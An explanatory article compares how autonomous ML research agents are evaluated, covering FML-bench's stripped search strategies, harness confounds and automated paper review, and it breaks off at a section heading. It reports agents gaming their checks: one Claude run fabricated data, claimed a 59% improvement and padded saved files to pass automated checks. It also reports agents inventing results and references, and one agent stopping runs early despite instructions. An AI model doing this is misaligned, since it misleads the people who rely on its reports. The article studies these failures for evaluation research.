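# Comparing the search strategies of autonomous research agents by removing their other modules

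## What is an autonomous research agent made of?

An autonomous research agent is a program that uses a language model to propose ideas, edit code, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. Most of these agents work on machine learning, where experiments are code that a computer can run and score without human help. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) finds the label used for systems as different as literature-review generators, full-paper pipelines and review agents. It leaves Autoresearch, an experimenting agent that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, out of its main comparison because Autoresearch produces an improved training script rather than a manuscript.

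Agents now do a growing share of AI research, so developers want to know which design choices make an agent better at it, and evaluators want to know what a high score reflects. AI systems have also begun to design research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that discovers new agents, and compares them with a strong human-designed agent. That agent scored above six others on the benchmark FML-bench, but the leading agents' scores differed little compared with the variation between repeated runs.

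How an agent searches is a design choice that has drawn particular attention. Some agents follow a single line of edits, while others grow a tree of alternatives or maintain a population of programs. Because complete agents also differ in many other ways, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, removed the other modules from six agents, kept each one's search strategy, and ran all six on the same machinery.

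### One task and one turn of the loop

FML-bench contains 18 research tasks, in each of which the agent tries to improve a published method. One task uses ColoredMNIST, a dataset introduced by *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It sorts the MNIST images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and tints every digit red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), a quarter of the images carry the wrong label, and the color agrees with the label for 90% of the images in one training set, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test set. A network that classifies by shape therefore has an expected accuracy of at most 75%, while one that classifies by color does better in training but fails badly on the test set.

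The agent's task is to improve empirical risk minimization (ERM), the most common way to train a classifier, which adjusts the network to minimize its average error on the training data. On this dataset, ERM learns to rely on color because color predicts the training labels better than shape does. The unmodified ERM code scores 0.287 on the FML-bench test, meaning it gets 28.7% correct, while guessing would get about 50%. The agent tries to raise this score by editing the code.

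At the start the agent receives a description of the task, the codebase, the baseline's validation results and a list of the files it may edit. The description casts the language model as "an ambitious AI PhD student" and permits both changes to ERM and entirely new algorithms. One turn of the loop might then go as follows:

1. The agent proposes an idea. It might add a penalty that grows when the best classifier for one training set differs from the best classifier for the other, on the reasoning that a rule based on color will differ between the two and a rule based on shape will not.
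2. A code editor turns the idea into a change in the training file.
3. An experiment runner trains the network with the new code and measures its accuracy on validation data, which the benchmark reserves for feedback during the search.
4. The agent receives this validation score, or an error message if the code crashed, and chooses its next move. It can build on the change, undo it, repair it, or return to an earlier version of the code and try something else.

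Zou, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *FML-bench*, an earlier study with eight tasks, write the loop compactly. At iteration *t* the agent forms a hypothesis *h<sub>t</sub>*, turns it into a code modification *m<sub>t</sub>*, and applies that to the previous codebase:

*C<sub>t</sub>* = *C<sub>t−1</sub>* ⊕ *m<sub>t</sub>*

Here ⊕ means "with this modification applied." The formula fits an agent that follows one line of edits. An agent that searches a tree may apply *m<sub>t</sub>* to any codebase it has produced so far, and how it picks one is a large part of what distinguishes it from other agents.

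In the 2026 study, Zou and colleagues allow 100 steps, where a step is one execution of the task's validation command. Calls to the language model for ideas or edits don't count as steps, so an agent can deliberate at length without using up its budget. A round is one complete run, and every agent gets three rounds on every task.

Something outside the language model has to keep the loop going. In the 2025 study, Zou and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the whole loop as written instructions, including one not to stop before the step limit. Claude Code still completed only about 7% of its assigned steps on average, and 3 out of 100 on ColoredMNIST. Often the model itself ended the run.

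### Why the final score comes from separate data

After the last step, FML-bench takes the code with the best validation score and runs it once on test data that the agent has never had access to. The validation score is biased upward because the agent has spent the whole search selecting for it, and a single run on new data avoids this bias. If none of the 100 edits had any real effect, and measured accuracy varied by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of the 100 measurements would typically be about 2.5 points above the true value, so the agent would appear to have made progress.

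*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) illustrates how much access to test data can raise a score. The paper introduced DomainBed, the codebase behind the ColoredMNIST task. ERM scored about 10% on the task's reversed-color data when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings without access to that data, and about 30% when they chose the settings using data of the same kind. They allow the second method only with a limit on how many times they can check the test domain, and even then they do not consider it valid benchmarking.

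A weakness of the 2025 version of FML-bench was that it used the same data for selection and scoring. Zou and colleagues reported the best test-set result over all steps and all three rounds. The 2026 version separates selection from scoring. The average gap between validation gain and test gain ranged from about 0.025 to 0.045 depending on the agent, on a scale where the full range of a typical metric counts as 1.

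Even a clean test score does not guarantee that the agent found anything interesting. On ColoredMNIST, code that gives every image the same answer would score about 50%, more than 20 points above the baseline, though the task description also asks the agent to maintain accuracy on the training domains. Two quite different agents tied for the best result on this task in the 2025 study, with a score of exactly 0.5036, and it seems more likely that both gave a constant answer than that both discovered something about generalization.

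### The complete research pipeline

Many research agents do much more than run this loop. The usual point of reference is the AI Scientist, which Lu, Lu and colleagues (*The AI Scientist*, 2024) presented as the first system to automate machine learning research from idea to finished paper. Its performance is now mainly of historical interest, but its first version (v1) shows the whole sequence clearly.

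The system starts from a small working codebase and brainstorms research ideas, each with a plan and the model's own ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work before running any experiments. For each remaining idea, the system runs a loop of up to five experiments. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, plans the experiments and edits the code. When an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider gets the error and can try to fix the code up to four times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a lab journal and revises the plan.

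After the experiments, Aider edits a plotting script to produce figures and fills in a conference paper template section by section. The system searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, to find papers to cite. Finally, a reviewer built on the language model GPT-4o reads the manuscript, scores it according to the guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and recommends acceptance or rejection. Lu and colleagues put the cost at less than $15 per paper. If this system worked on ColoredMNIST, only the experiments in the middle could directly change the accuracy from 0.287, because the figures, manuscript and review would all come after the code had been scored.

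The order is not fixed, however. In v1, the figures are made for the paper, and the model that runs the experiments works from text alone. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a newer version in which a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, inspects the plots after each successful run. If it finds a misleading figure or a missing legend, the system marks that experiment as buggy, even though the code ran. Plot analysis is therefore part of the loop and can affect which experiment the system extends next.

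*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses similar parts to work on an idea that a human supplies. One language-model agent, in the role of a PhD student, first collects papers from the arXiv preprint server, starting from the abstracts of the 20 most relevant. It then agrees on a plan with a second agent in the role of a postdoc, and other agents prepare the data. A module called mle-solver runs the experiment loop. It keeps a collection of its best programs, picks one, and either rewrites a range of lines or replaces the whole file. If the new program does not run, mle-solver tries up to three times to repair it.

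Unlike in FML-bench, the feedback that guides its search is a language model's judgment rather than a measured accuracy. The model rates each program from 0 to 1 for how well the code and its output fit the research plan. The agents then discuss the results, and a module called paper-solver drafts the report. Three reviewer agents assess the report, and the PhD agent may respond by going back to planning or experimentation, which can restart the search.

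### Three layers

Zou and colleagues sort the parts of such systems into three layers. The table applies their division to The AI Scientist v1.

| Layer | What it does | Examples in The AI Scientist v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search strategy | Decides what the agent tries next | A batch of ideas, a separate chain of experiments for each, the prompts that produce them |
| Execution infrastructure | Carries out the decision and returns the result | The Aider code editor, the program that runs experiments and collects scores |
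| Auxiliary modules | Add functions around the experiment loop | Literature retrieval, paper writing, automated review |

The search strategy includes the search topology (the shape of the search, such as a line, a tree or a population), the rule for selecting which code to build on, the agent's memory of earlier experiments, and its prompts. Execution infrastructure also displays scores and separates validation data from test data. An agent in its full configuration has all three layers, as its authors released it. A stripped agent keeps only its search strategy and runs on infrastructure shared with the agents it competes against.

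Dividing an agent into layers takes some judgment. Zou and colleagues treat Aider as a code editor and replace it, but in v1 Aider also plans the experiments and revises the plan after each result, which are both part of strategy. Literature retrieval is also hard to classify. They treat it as auxiliary but acknowledge that it can help generate ideas.

Three further terms are useful for describing what happens inside these layers and between agents.

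The **backbone model** is the language model that an agent calls. Autoresearch, for example, can run on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same search rule. Zou and colleagues found that its average improvement was higher with Gemini.

An **operator** is an instruction that turns existing code into a new candidate. AIDE, an agent that searches a tree of programs, has an "improve" operator for code that works and a "debug" operator for code that crashed.

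A **confound** is a difference between the compared agents, other than the factor under study, that can also change the score. In the 2025 study, Zou and colleagues ran Claude Code on Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and the other two agents on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Claude Code's weaker results could come from its narrow search, its backbone model, or both.

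## Why does a contest between complete agents not show which search strategy is better?

Suppose one research agent scores higher than another, and the two differ in search strategy, code editor, auxiliary modules and backbone model. The gap between their scores is the sum of the effects of these four differences and the interactions between them. Two parts interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a tree search helps only if the editor can implement the ideas it produces.

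With just two of these parts, strategy and editor, the sum is:

*score gap* = *effect of strategy* + *effect of editor* + *interaction*

A contest measures only the left side of the equation, so all three terms on the right remain unknown. With four parts, there are 15 unknown terms, and 11 of them are interactions.

The table below gives invented scores for four agents that differ only in strategy and editor.

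| Search strategy | Editor changes one file at a time | Editor changes any file |
|---|---|---|
| Single line of edits | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Tree | 0.11 | 0.20 |

In a contest between the top-left and bottom-right agents, the scores differ by 0.10. Switching only the search strategy to a tree adds 0.01, and switching only the editor adds 0.02. The other 0.07 appears only when both are switched. A contest between the remaining two agents is also misleading, because the tree search loses, 0.11 to 0.12, even though it beats the single line when both use the same editor, whichever editor that is.

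Repeating the contest reduces random variation, but the measured gap between the agents still combines the effects of their search strategies and other modules. Testing every combination of modules (a factorial design) would separate these effects, but four modules with two versions each would already require 16 agents.

### How much the rest of the agent matters

Benchmarks of language models suggest that the other parts of an agent can have large effects, so confounding may be a serious problem. These benchmarks try to compare models but have to run each one inside a harness, which can also affect the results. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the whole program around the model, so it can include all three layers of an agent.

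*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the software engineering problems in SWE-bench Pro in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. This gap of 9.5 percentage points, with the same model, is larger than the gains of two to four points that papers often present as meaningful advances between models. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, *Position* (2026) finds differences of 20 points or more between harnesses that all run Claude Opus 4.6. It also cites evidence that how well a scaffold works depends strongly on how it fits with the model, and that changing the model inside one scaffold can double or triple the share of problems solved.

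A harness can also hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) varies how many of the important decisions the harness makes. When the harness makes all of them and the model only fills in templates, different models get the same score. When the model does everything, differences appear, but a weak model can then score low either because it made a bad decision or because it got a mechanical step wrong, such as writing out the final records. Similarly, a research agent with good ideas and an unreliable editor could score as low as an agent with bad ideas.

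This evidence comes mostly from software tasks. It shows that the harness, the program around the model, matters a great deal. But the search strategy is only one part of the harness, so the evidence doesn't show which part is responsible.

### The first FML-bench study

The 2025 version of FML-bench shows how several confounds can combine. Zou and colleagues chose three agents because they search in different ways. The AI Scientist v1 tests many separate ideas, AIDE grows a tree, and Claude Code followed a prompt to refine a single line of work. The AI Scientist had the best result on four of the eight tasks when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on two more when it ran on GPT-5, one of them a tie with Claude Code. Zou and colleagues concluded that exploring a wide range of ideas works better than refining one, provided the search also has some basic depth.

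However, the agents did very different amounts of searching. Every agent had a budget of 100 steps per round, but only The AI Scientist used all of it. The table shows averages over the eight tasks. The number of working experiments is calculated from the share of budgeted steps that each agent ran and the share of those that produced a valid result.

| Agent and model | Steps run | Working experiments | Tokens per step |
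|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, GPT-5 | 100 | 92 | 0.06 million |
| The AI Scientist, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 87 | 0.05 million |
| AIDE, GPT-5 | 38 | 27 | 0.03 million |
| AIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 56 | 0.04 million |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.1 | 7 | 6 | 1.77 million |

AIDE missed steps for reasons unrelated to tree search. Zou and colleagues ran it through Weco, a commercial cloud version whose servers sometimes failed during a run, and they had limited control over its internals. On ColoredMNIST, AIDE with GPT-5 ran two steps, one of which failed. Its final score exactly matched the baseline, but one working experiment is too few to judge tree search.

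An agent that runs more experiments has more chances to find a real improvement. It also has more chances to get a high score by luck, because the 2025 study reported each agent's best test-set result. If scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the extra experiments would put The AI Scientist about one point ahead of Claude Code. That lead is too small to explain the largest gaps in the study. Agents that ran fewer experiments also had fewer chances to find real improvements, which probably mattered more.

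#### Editing one file at a time

Early stopping cannot explain all of AIDE's failures. One task asks the agent to improve a method that learns to classify images from a few labeled examples. AIDE with Gemini ran all 100 steps on this task and still finished at the baseline accuracy of 65.5%, while The AI Scientist with Gemini reached 82.3%.

AIDE could edit only one file at a time, and Zou and colleagues suggest that this may be the reason. Research code usually spans many files, and AIDE sometimes wrote new components that the rest of the program never used. On this task, about 71% of its steps failed to produce a valid result. A tree search with a better editor might have done much better, as in the invented example above.

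#### The choice of model

The comparison between The AI Scientist and AIDE is cleaner in one respect, because both ran on the same two models. The AI Scientist did better on five of the eight tasks with Gemini, but AIDE did better on five of the eight with GPT-5, even though AIDE ran only 38% of its steps.

The task on continual learning, in which a network has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, shows how much the model can change the result:

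| Agent | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 42.8% | 78.1% |
| AIDE | 43.7% | 36.6% |

The AI Scientist gained 35 points when the model changed, while AIDE lost seven. This reversed the order of the agents, so it is hard to draw a general conclusion about broad search from their ranking.

One of The AI Scientist's wins with Gemini also depends on a questionable metric. The privacy task uses AUC to measure how well an attacker can tell whether an image was in the training data, where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. The benchmark treated lower values as better, even below 0.5, so The AI Scientist won with 0.175. But an attacker could reverse that attack's predictions and get 0.825, slightly better than the 0.811 that the attack achieved against the original code. The 2026 version of the benchmark rewards values close to 0.5. If the 2025 results were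 rescored this way, The AI Scientist and AIDE would each win four tasks with either model, though neither agent was aiming for 0.5 at the time.

#### Diversity and early stopping

Zou and colleagues also offered more direct evidence for broad search. They converted each version of the code into a vector and measured how widely the vectors from an agent's best round spread around their average. More diverse code was associated with better performance on six of the eight tasks, and the correlation reached 0.96 on continual learning.

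Each correlation rests on only five points, one for each combination of agent and model. Early stopping could also produce a positive correlation by itself, because a shorter run has less time to try different approaches and less time to improve. In the extreme case, AIDE had only one working experiment on ColoredMNIST, so its diversity was zero, since one version of the code cannot differ from its own average. That point helped produce the task's correlation of 0.72.

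Some of the results favor narrow search. Zou and colleagues counted how many steps each agent needed to match the best result of the weakest agent on a task. Claude Code, which makes a single sequence of edits, needed fewer than four on average, while The AI Scientist needed about 16 with GPT-5 and 26 with Gemini. On the privacy task the figures were 2, 47 and 83. But a step of Claude Code used about 30 times as many tokens as a step of The AI Scientist, and it ran on a different model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of search strategy either.

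The agents also received different amounts of help. Zou and colleagues repaired and extended The AI Scientist's code to work with the benchmark, while they gave Claude Code a set of instructions. They also protected the evaluation files differently for each agent: they restored the files before each of The AI Scientist's evaluations, relied on AIDE's inability to edit a second file, and restricted Claude Code's permissions.

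None of this proves that broad search is worse. Claude Code might have lost even with 100 steps and the same model as the others. But the conclusion did not hold in a more controlled test. When Zou and colleagues gave the agents the same model and shared infrastructure in the 2026 study, The AI Scientist v1 fell behind AIDE, and the diversity of an agent's solutions no longer predicted its score.

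### When the model stays the same

Using the same model for every agent removes only one confound. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) compared two scaffolds on 48 tasks. In each task, the agent receives a research paper with its code and data, and a run succeeds if the agent beats the paper's published result.

The first scaffold, Modular, is a standard design adapted from the evaluator METR. It manages the conversation history, calls the model, checks or selects among the model's outputs, and executes commands. Moukpe and colleagues built the second, ARG, which adds a structured search. They gave each scaffold the same total time per task, either as four runs of up to six hours or two runs of up to 12 hours.

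| Model and time limit | Success with Modular | Success with ARG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 6 hours | 9.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5, 12 hours | 15.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 6 hours | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 12 hours | 22.9% | 19.8% |

Changing the scaffold more than tripled GPT-5's success rate at both time limits. It raised Claude's success rate by about six points at six hours but lowered it by three at 12 hours. The effect of ARG in these results therefore depends on the model.

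GPT-5's gain may not come from search alone, because ARG differs from Modular in other ways too. ARG's search explores a tree of solutions, can backtrack, and can keep several promising paths open at once. But ARG also analyzes failures to guide its next attempt at debugging, and it has a different system for deciding what to keep in the model's limited context. Its limits on run time, iterations and debugging vary with the task, from 25 to 500 iterations and from 5 to 15 levels of debugging.

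Debugging could matter a great deal because the tasks use real research code, and agents often run into missing packages, timeouts and data in the wrong shape. A scaffold that recovers better from these problems would succeed more often even if its ideas were no better and it never searched a tree. Moukpe and colleagues did not run an ablation (removing one component at a time and measuring the change), and they acknowledge that they cannot tell which components made the difference.

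GPT-5's gain with ARG did not come from using more tokens or time. In the six-hour runs, it used 10.3 million tokens with ARG, compared with 11.2 million with Modular, and finished in 2.4 hours instead of 4.2. Claude's results are harder to interpret. It used about eight times as many tokens with ARG as with Modular in the six-hour runs, but in the 12-hour runs with ARG it stopped after only 0.8 hours on average. As with Claude Code on FML-bench, a low score might reflect when the agent stopped more than how it searched.

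Even the comparison between time limits is confounded, because the number of attempts also changed. GPT-5 with ARG succeeded in a larger share of its runs when it had 12 hours, but it had only two attempts at each task instead of four. The share of tasks on which it succeeded at least once fell from 62.5% to 56.2%.

#### Specification gaming

The scaffolds also differed in how often agents resorted to specification gaming, which means getting a good score without doing the task. With Modular, Moukpe and colleagues flagged 33.3% of Claude's runs at the six-hour limit and 47.9% at the 12-hour limit, compared with about 10% of GPT-5's runs at both limits. They flagged no runs with ARG, though they did not measure how often their audit misses gaming.

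One run shows why it would be premature to credit tree search for this difference. Claude was using Modular to improve a model that predicts molecular properties. It spent more than four hours on real attempts, which failed because of missing packages, mismatched data and timeouts. Eventually, even loading PyTorch, the library the task relied on, hung the system. Claude then generated random data, computed an error on it, and reported a 59% improvement. It also altered the recorded number of training batches and padded the saved model with random numbers so the files would pass the automatic checks.

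The run began with a broken environment, and Moukpe and colleagues report repeated technical failures in 89% of the gaming runs they analyzed. Perhaps ARG had less gaming because it was better at getting past such failures. Moukpe and colleagues caution that the association between failures and gaming does not establish a cause. Testing this explanation would require changing the debugging and search components separately.

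Gaming also makes the success rates harder to compare. A run that fabricates its data has stopped searching, so its failure is weak evidence about the search strategy. For one task, detecting industrial defects, the detailed results list all four of Claude's six-hour Modular runs both as successes and as gaming, with an average score of zero. The success rates may therefore include runs that the audit rejected.

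### Competitive testing and controlled experiments

This problem predates AI agents. In *Testing Heuristics*, Hooker (1995) complained that most experiments on search algorithms were like races, in which researchers published an algorithm if it won and wrote it off if it lost. Hooker called this competitive testing and argued that it shows which algorithm is faster but not why. Authors put every clever device they can think of into their algorithms, so it is usually impossible to tell which device caused a win.

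Contests between complete agents are also hard to make fair. Researchers can adjust fairly easily for differences between computers, but much less easily for differences in programming skill, tuning, and the effort that went into each program. Comparisons with commercial software are even harder to make fair because vendors keep some features secret, and Hooker considered the scientific value of such comparisons "practically nil." The first FML-bench study raises a similar concern because it used Weco's cloud service to represent tree search.

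Hooker's alternative was the controlled experiment, and his main example was the satisfiability problem. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every formula in a set true, where the formulas are statements such as "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*." One common algorithm picks a variable, tries one value, simplifies the formulas, and continues with another variable. If it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. The branching rule determines which variable to pick and which value to try first.

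Competition results could not confirm many researchers' belief that a good branching rule was the key to a fast program, because the competing programs also differed in many other ways. Hooker argued that the right test is to run programs that are identical except for the branching rule.

He also wanted experiments to explain why one rule is better than another. He and a colleague tested two explanations. One was that good rules choose the branch most likely to contain a solution, and the other was that they simplify the remaining formulas as much as possible. The researchers built mathematical models of both ideas and used them to predict which rules would do best. The experiments clearly contradicted the first explanation and were consistent with the second.

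The programs in this study were deliberately plain, and they were slower than some that other researchers had already published, so by the standards of competitive testing the study contributed nothing. Hooker replied that the extra features in faster programs would have obscured the effect of the branching rule.

Hooker also recommended measuring performance by counting the points at which the algorithm branches instead of the seconds it takes, because both explanations make predictions about the size of the search tree. FML-bench similarly sets its budget in steps. Hooker anticipated the objection that an algorithm might search a smaller tree only because it does more work at each point. He proposed studying that trade-off explicitly by modeling and measuring the work at each point too. The same applies to research agents, which can spend very different amounts of computation on choosing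 each experiment.

Hooker considered competitions suitable for development, where the goal is a finished product, but not for research, where the goal is to understand what works. A company choosing an existing research agent can reasonably compare complete agents on its own tasks, since it will get the editor and the other modules along with the search strategy. Someone designing a new agent, however, needs to know which of those parts to copy.

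Hooker's method is harder to apply to research agents than to branching rules. A branching rule is a small, well-defined part of a program, so a programmer can replace it without changing the rest. An agent's search strategy is not clearly separated from its other functions. Aider, for example, both edits code and plans experiments. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts of an agent belong to its search strategy before they can hold the rest constant.

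## What do paper writing, automated review and plot analysis do to a comparison?

Zou and colleagues removed paper writing, automated review and plot analysis from every agent that had them. They argue that these modules are not involved in the central decision of the search, which is what to try next. The argument holds for writing and review whenever both begin after the last experiment, as in The AI Scientist v1.

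Writing and review can still distort a comparison if the evaluators judge the paper instead of the code, if the agent runs more experiments in response to a review, or if the budget is set in tokens, dollars or hours, which writing and review also use up. Plot analysis raises a different problem, because some agents use it during the search to choose the next experiment.

### Judging the paper instead of the code

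Many research questions have no single metric to improve, so evaluators often grade the manuscript. The grade depends on the experiments and on how well the agent writes about them.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) came close to measuring the effect of writing alone. The benchmark contains 201 open-ended research tasks based on workshops at machine learning conferences. For ten of them, Claude Code ran the experiments, and three language models each wrote papers from the resulting reports, figures and logs. Two judge models scored the papers.

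| Model that wrote the paper | Clarity | Soundness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.25 | 5.05 | 5.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.80 | 5.85 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.05 | 6.05 | 6.60 |

The soundness rating differed by a full point between papers about the same experiments, even though soundness should depend mostly on the experiments. In a comparison of complete agents, that point would look like a difference in research quality. The estimate is rough because there were only ten tasks. The judges were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they may also have rated their own writing higher than o4-mini's.

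#### Reviewing a paper with and without its code

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. Its system, ResearchArena, gives a coding agent a research area and short guidelines. The agent comes up with an idea, runs experiments, writes a paper and revises its own work. Three agents made three attempts in each of 13 areas of computer science, which produced 117 papers.

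Each paper went through three kinds of review:

- The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system, scored the manuscript alone. It uses the 0 to 10 scale of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.
- All three agents reviewed the paper with access to its code, logs and results, and checked its references online.
- Two of the researchers compared the paper with its files by hand.

The table shows the results. The scores in the second row come from subtracting the reported drops from the first row.

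| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with access to the files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points when the reviewer had only the manuscripts, but by 0.09 when reviewers could inspect the files. Access to the files may not explain the whole change, because the reviewers were also different and each agent reviewed its own papers along with the others. But Claude Code's score fell twice as far as Codex's, whereas a reviewer that was merely harsher would have lowered both scores by about the same amount.

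The type of review could reverse a comparison between research areas. The manuscript-only reviewer scored Codex's papers 0.61 points higher in areas that need graphics processors, such as computer vision, than in areas that do not, such as compiler optimization. The reviewer with access to the files scored them 0.03 points lower in the areas that need graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write more polished papers in well-established fields like vision but have more trouble running the experiments correctly.

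The manuscript-only reviewer was also poor at separating good human papers from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average than the rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.52 points higher. The human gap is larger partly because the conference based its decisions on those scores. The manuscript-only reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers, even though the researchers concluded that none of the 117 agent papers met the standard of a top conference.

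#### Fabricated results

A paper that does not match its files may report numbers the experiments never produced, or describe a method the code does not contain. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported baselines it had never run. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. They tested the experiment stage on only ten tasks, with Claude Code running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now far behind the best. Rates in ResearchArena ranged from 5% to 77%, which suggests that no single rate applies to agents in general.

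In MLR-Bench, agents tended to make up results after their code failed to run, and Claude Code occasionally did the same in ResearchArena. Grading manuscripts can therefore favor an agent that hides a failure over one that reports it. FML-bench is less exposed to this problem because it runs the final code itself and ignores what the agent claims about it.

Human reviewers who see only the manuscript can miss serious problems too. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to an ICLR workshop. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance. It reported that a method for helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways did not work, and reviewers praised how clearly it presented this negative result. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the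 training data, which could make the results unreliable. They also found that one claim contradicted the paper's own figure.

Acceptance is also a weak measure when developers select which papers to submit. Yamada and colleagues chose three ideas from about 40, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. They disclosed this and said they were testing whether the system could produce an acceptable paper at all, not how often it would. To compare search strategies, we need to know how often each one leads to an acceptable paper, and an acceptance doesn't show that unless the developers also report how many papers they generated and discarded.

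Checking papers against their code could make paper-based comparisons more reliable. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, which searches an agent's code for evidence of each claim in its paper and also runs the code. But this requires developers to release the necessary files. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) finds that 83% of systems come with code, but only 38% come with the random seeds and execution traces needed to repeat a run independently.

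#### The best case for automated reviewers

The strongest evidence for automated review comes from Lu and colleagues' 2026 paper on The AI Scientist. Their automated reviewer writes five independent reviews of a manuscript, and a language model acting as area chair combines them into a decision. They measured its balanced accuracy on papers submitted to ICLR. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers it accepts and the share of rejected papers it rejects, so guessing would score about 50%.

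The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024. Its language model's training data might have included the decisions on those papers, so Lu and colleagues also tested the reviewer on papers from 2025, which postdate that data, and it scored 66%. Human reviewers also scored 66% by this measure in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment, in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. The comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

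However, the same balanced accuracy can hide opposite mistakes:

| | Accepts a paper that should be rejected | Rejects a paper that should be accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer (ICLR 2025) | 52% | 17% |

Here "should" refers to the conference's actual decision or, in the human case, to the other committee's decision. The human committees often rejected papers that their counterparts had accepted, while the automated reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. The Stanford reviewer in ResearchArena was similarly lenient. Zhang and colleagues judged that 52% of its reviews of rejected papers amounted to an acceptance.

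Leniency in an automated reviewer is a serious weakness when comparing research agents, because most of their papers fall below the standard of a major conference. If the reviewer accepts half of the weak papers, the number of acceptances is a poor measure of which agent's papers are better.

Automated review works better when the writing process stays the same and only the search changes. Lu and colleagues used their automated reviewer this way to compare versions of The AI Scientist that ran different numbers of experiments. Papers from longer searches scored higher on average, so the scores reflected something about the amount of research behind a paper. But it is unclear whether the longer searches found better results or just gave the system more material to write about.

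### Reviews that lead to more experiments

When an agent can return to its experiments after a review, as Agent Laboratory can, the review becomes part of the search. An agent with a good reviewer might then beat one with a better search topology.

The effect of a review depends on what the agent does with it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this in two case studies. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for language model calls, additional GPU credits and full web access. Those researchers then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

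Kirgis and colleagues call this method shadow evaluation. It avoids some of the problems of ordinary peer review because the graders have spent months on the same question, and the agent cannot find the answer online. Its main weakness is that the graders know an AI system wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own approach to the question. It is also expensive, which is why the study covers only two papers.

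Both agents completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders criticized the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. A third run, which gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had nearly all the same problems. Stronger models have come out since, so these grades may underestimate what agents can do now.

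The agents also had to request AI reviews of their drafts as they worked. The reviewers were more useful here than in the contests above. Over dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the issues that the human graders later raised. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents had given up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction afterward. In these runs, review seems to have changed the manuscript much more than the search.

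Earlier feedback can have a larger effect. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-6.1 Sol does the research and other models criticize it at two points. Before the main experiments, one model comments on the agent's five best research questions. After the first draft, Claude Opus 5.5 reruns the study from its records and writes a review, and the agent has two hours to respond.

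Fujimura reports all five runs of the final system. In every run, the early critique changed what the agent compared or how it measured the result. The later review found problems with the interpretation of results in the first drafts, which the agent then corrected. Fujimura did not run the system without the critic or the reviewer, so it is unclear how much either improved the research. But a comparison that removed both as "review" would remove one module that affected the choice of experiments and another that mainly affected the conclusions.

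### Budgets that writing and review use up

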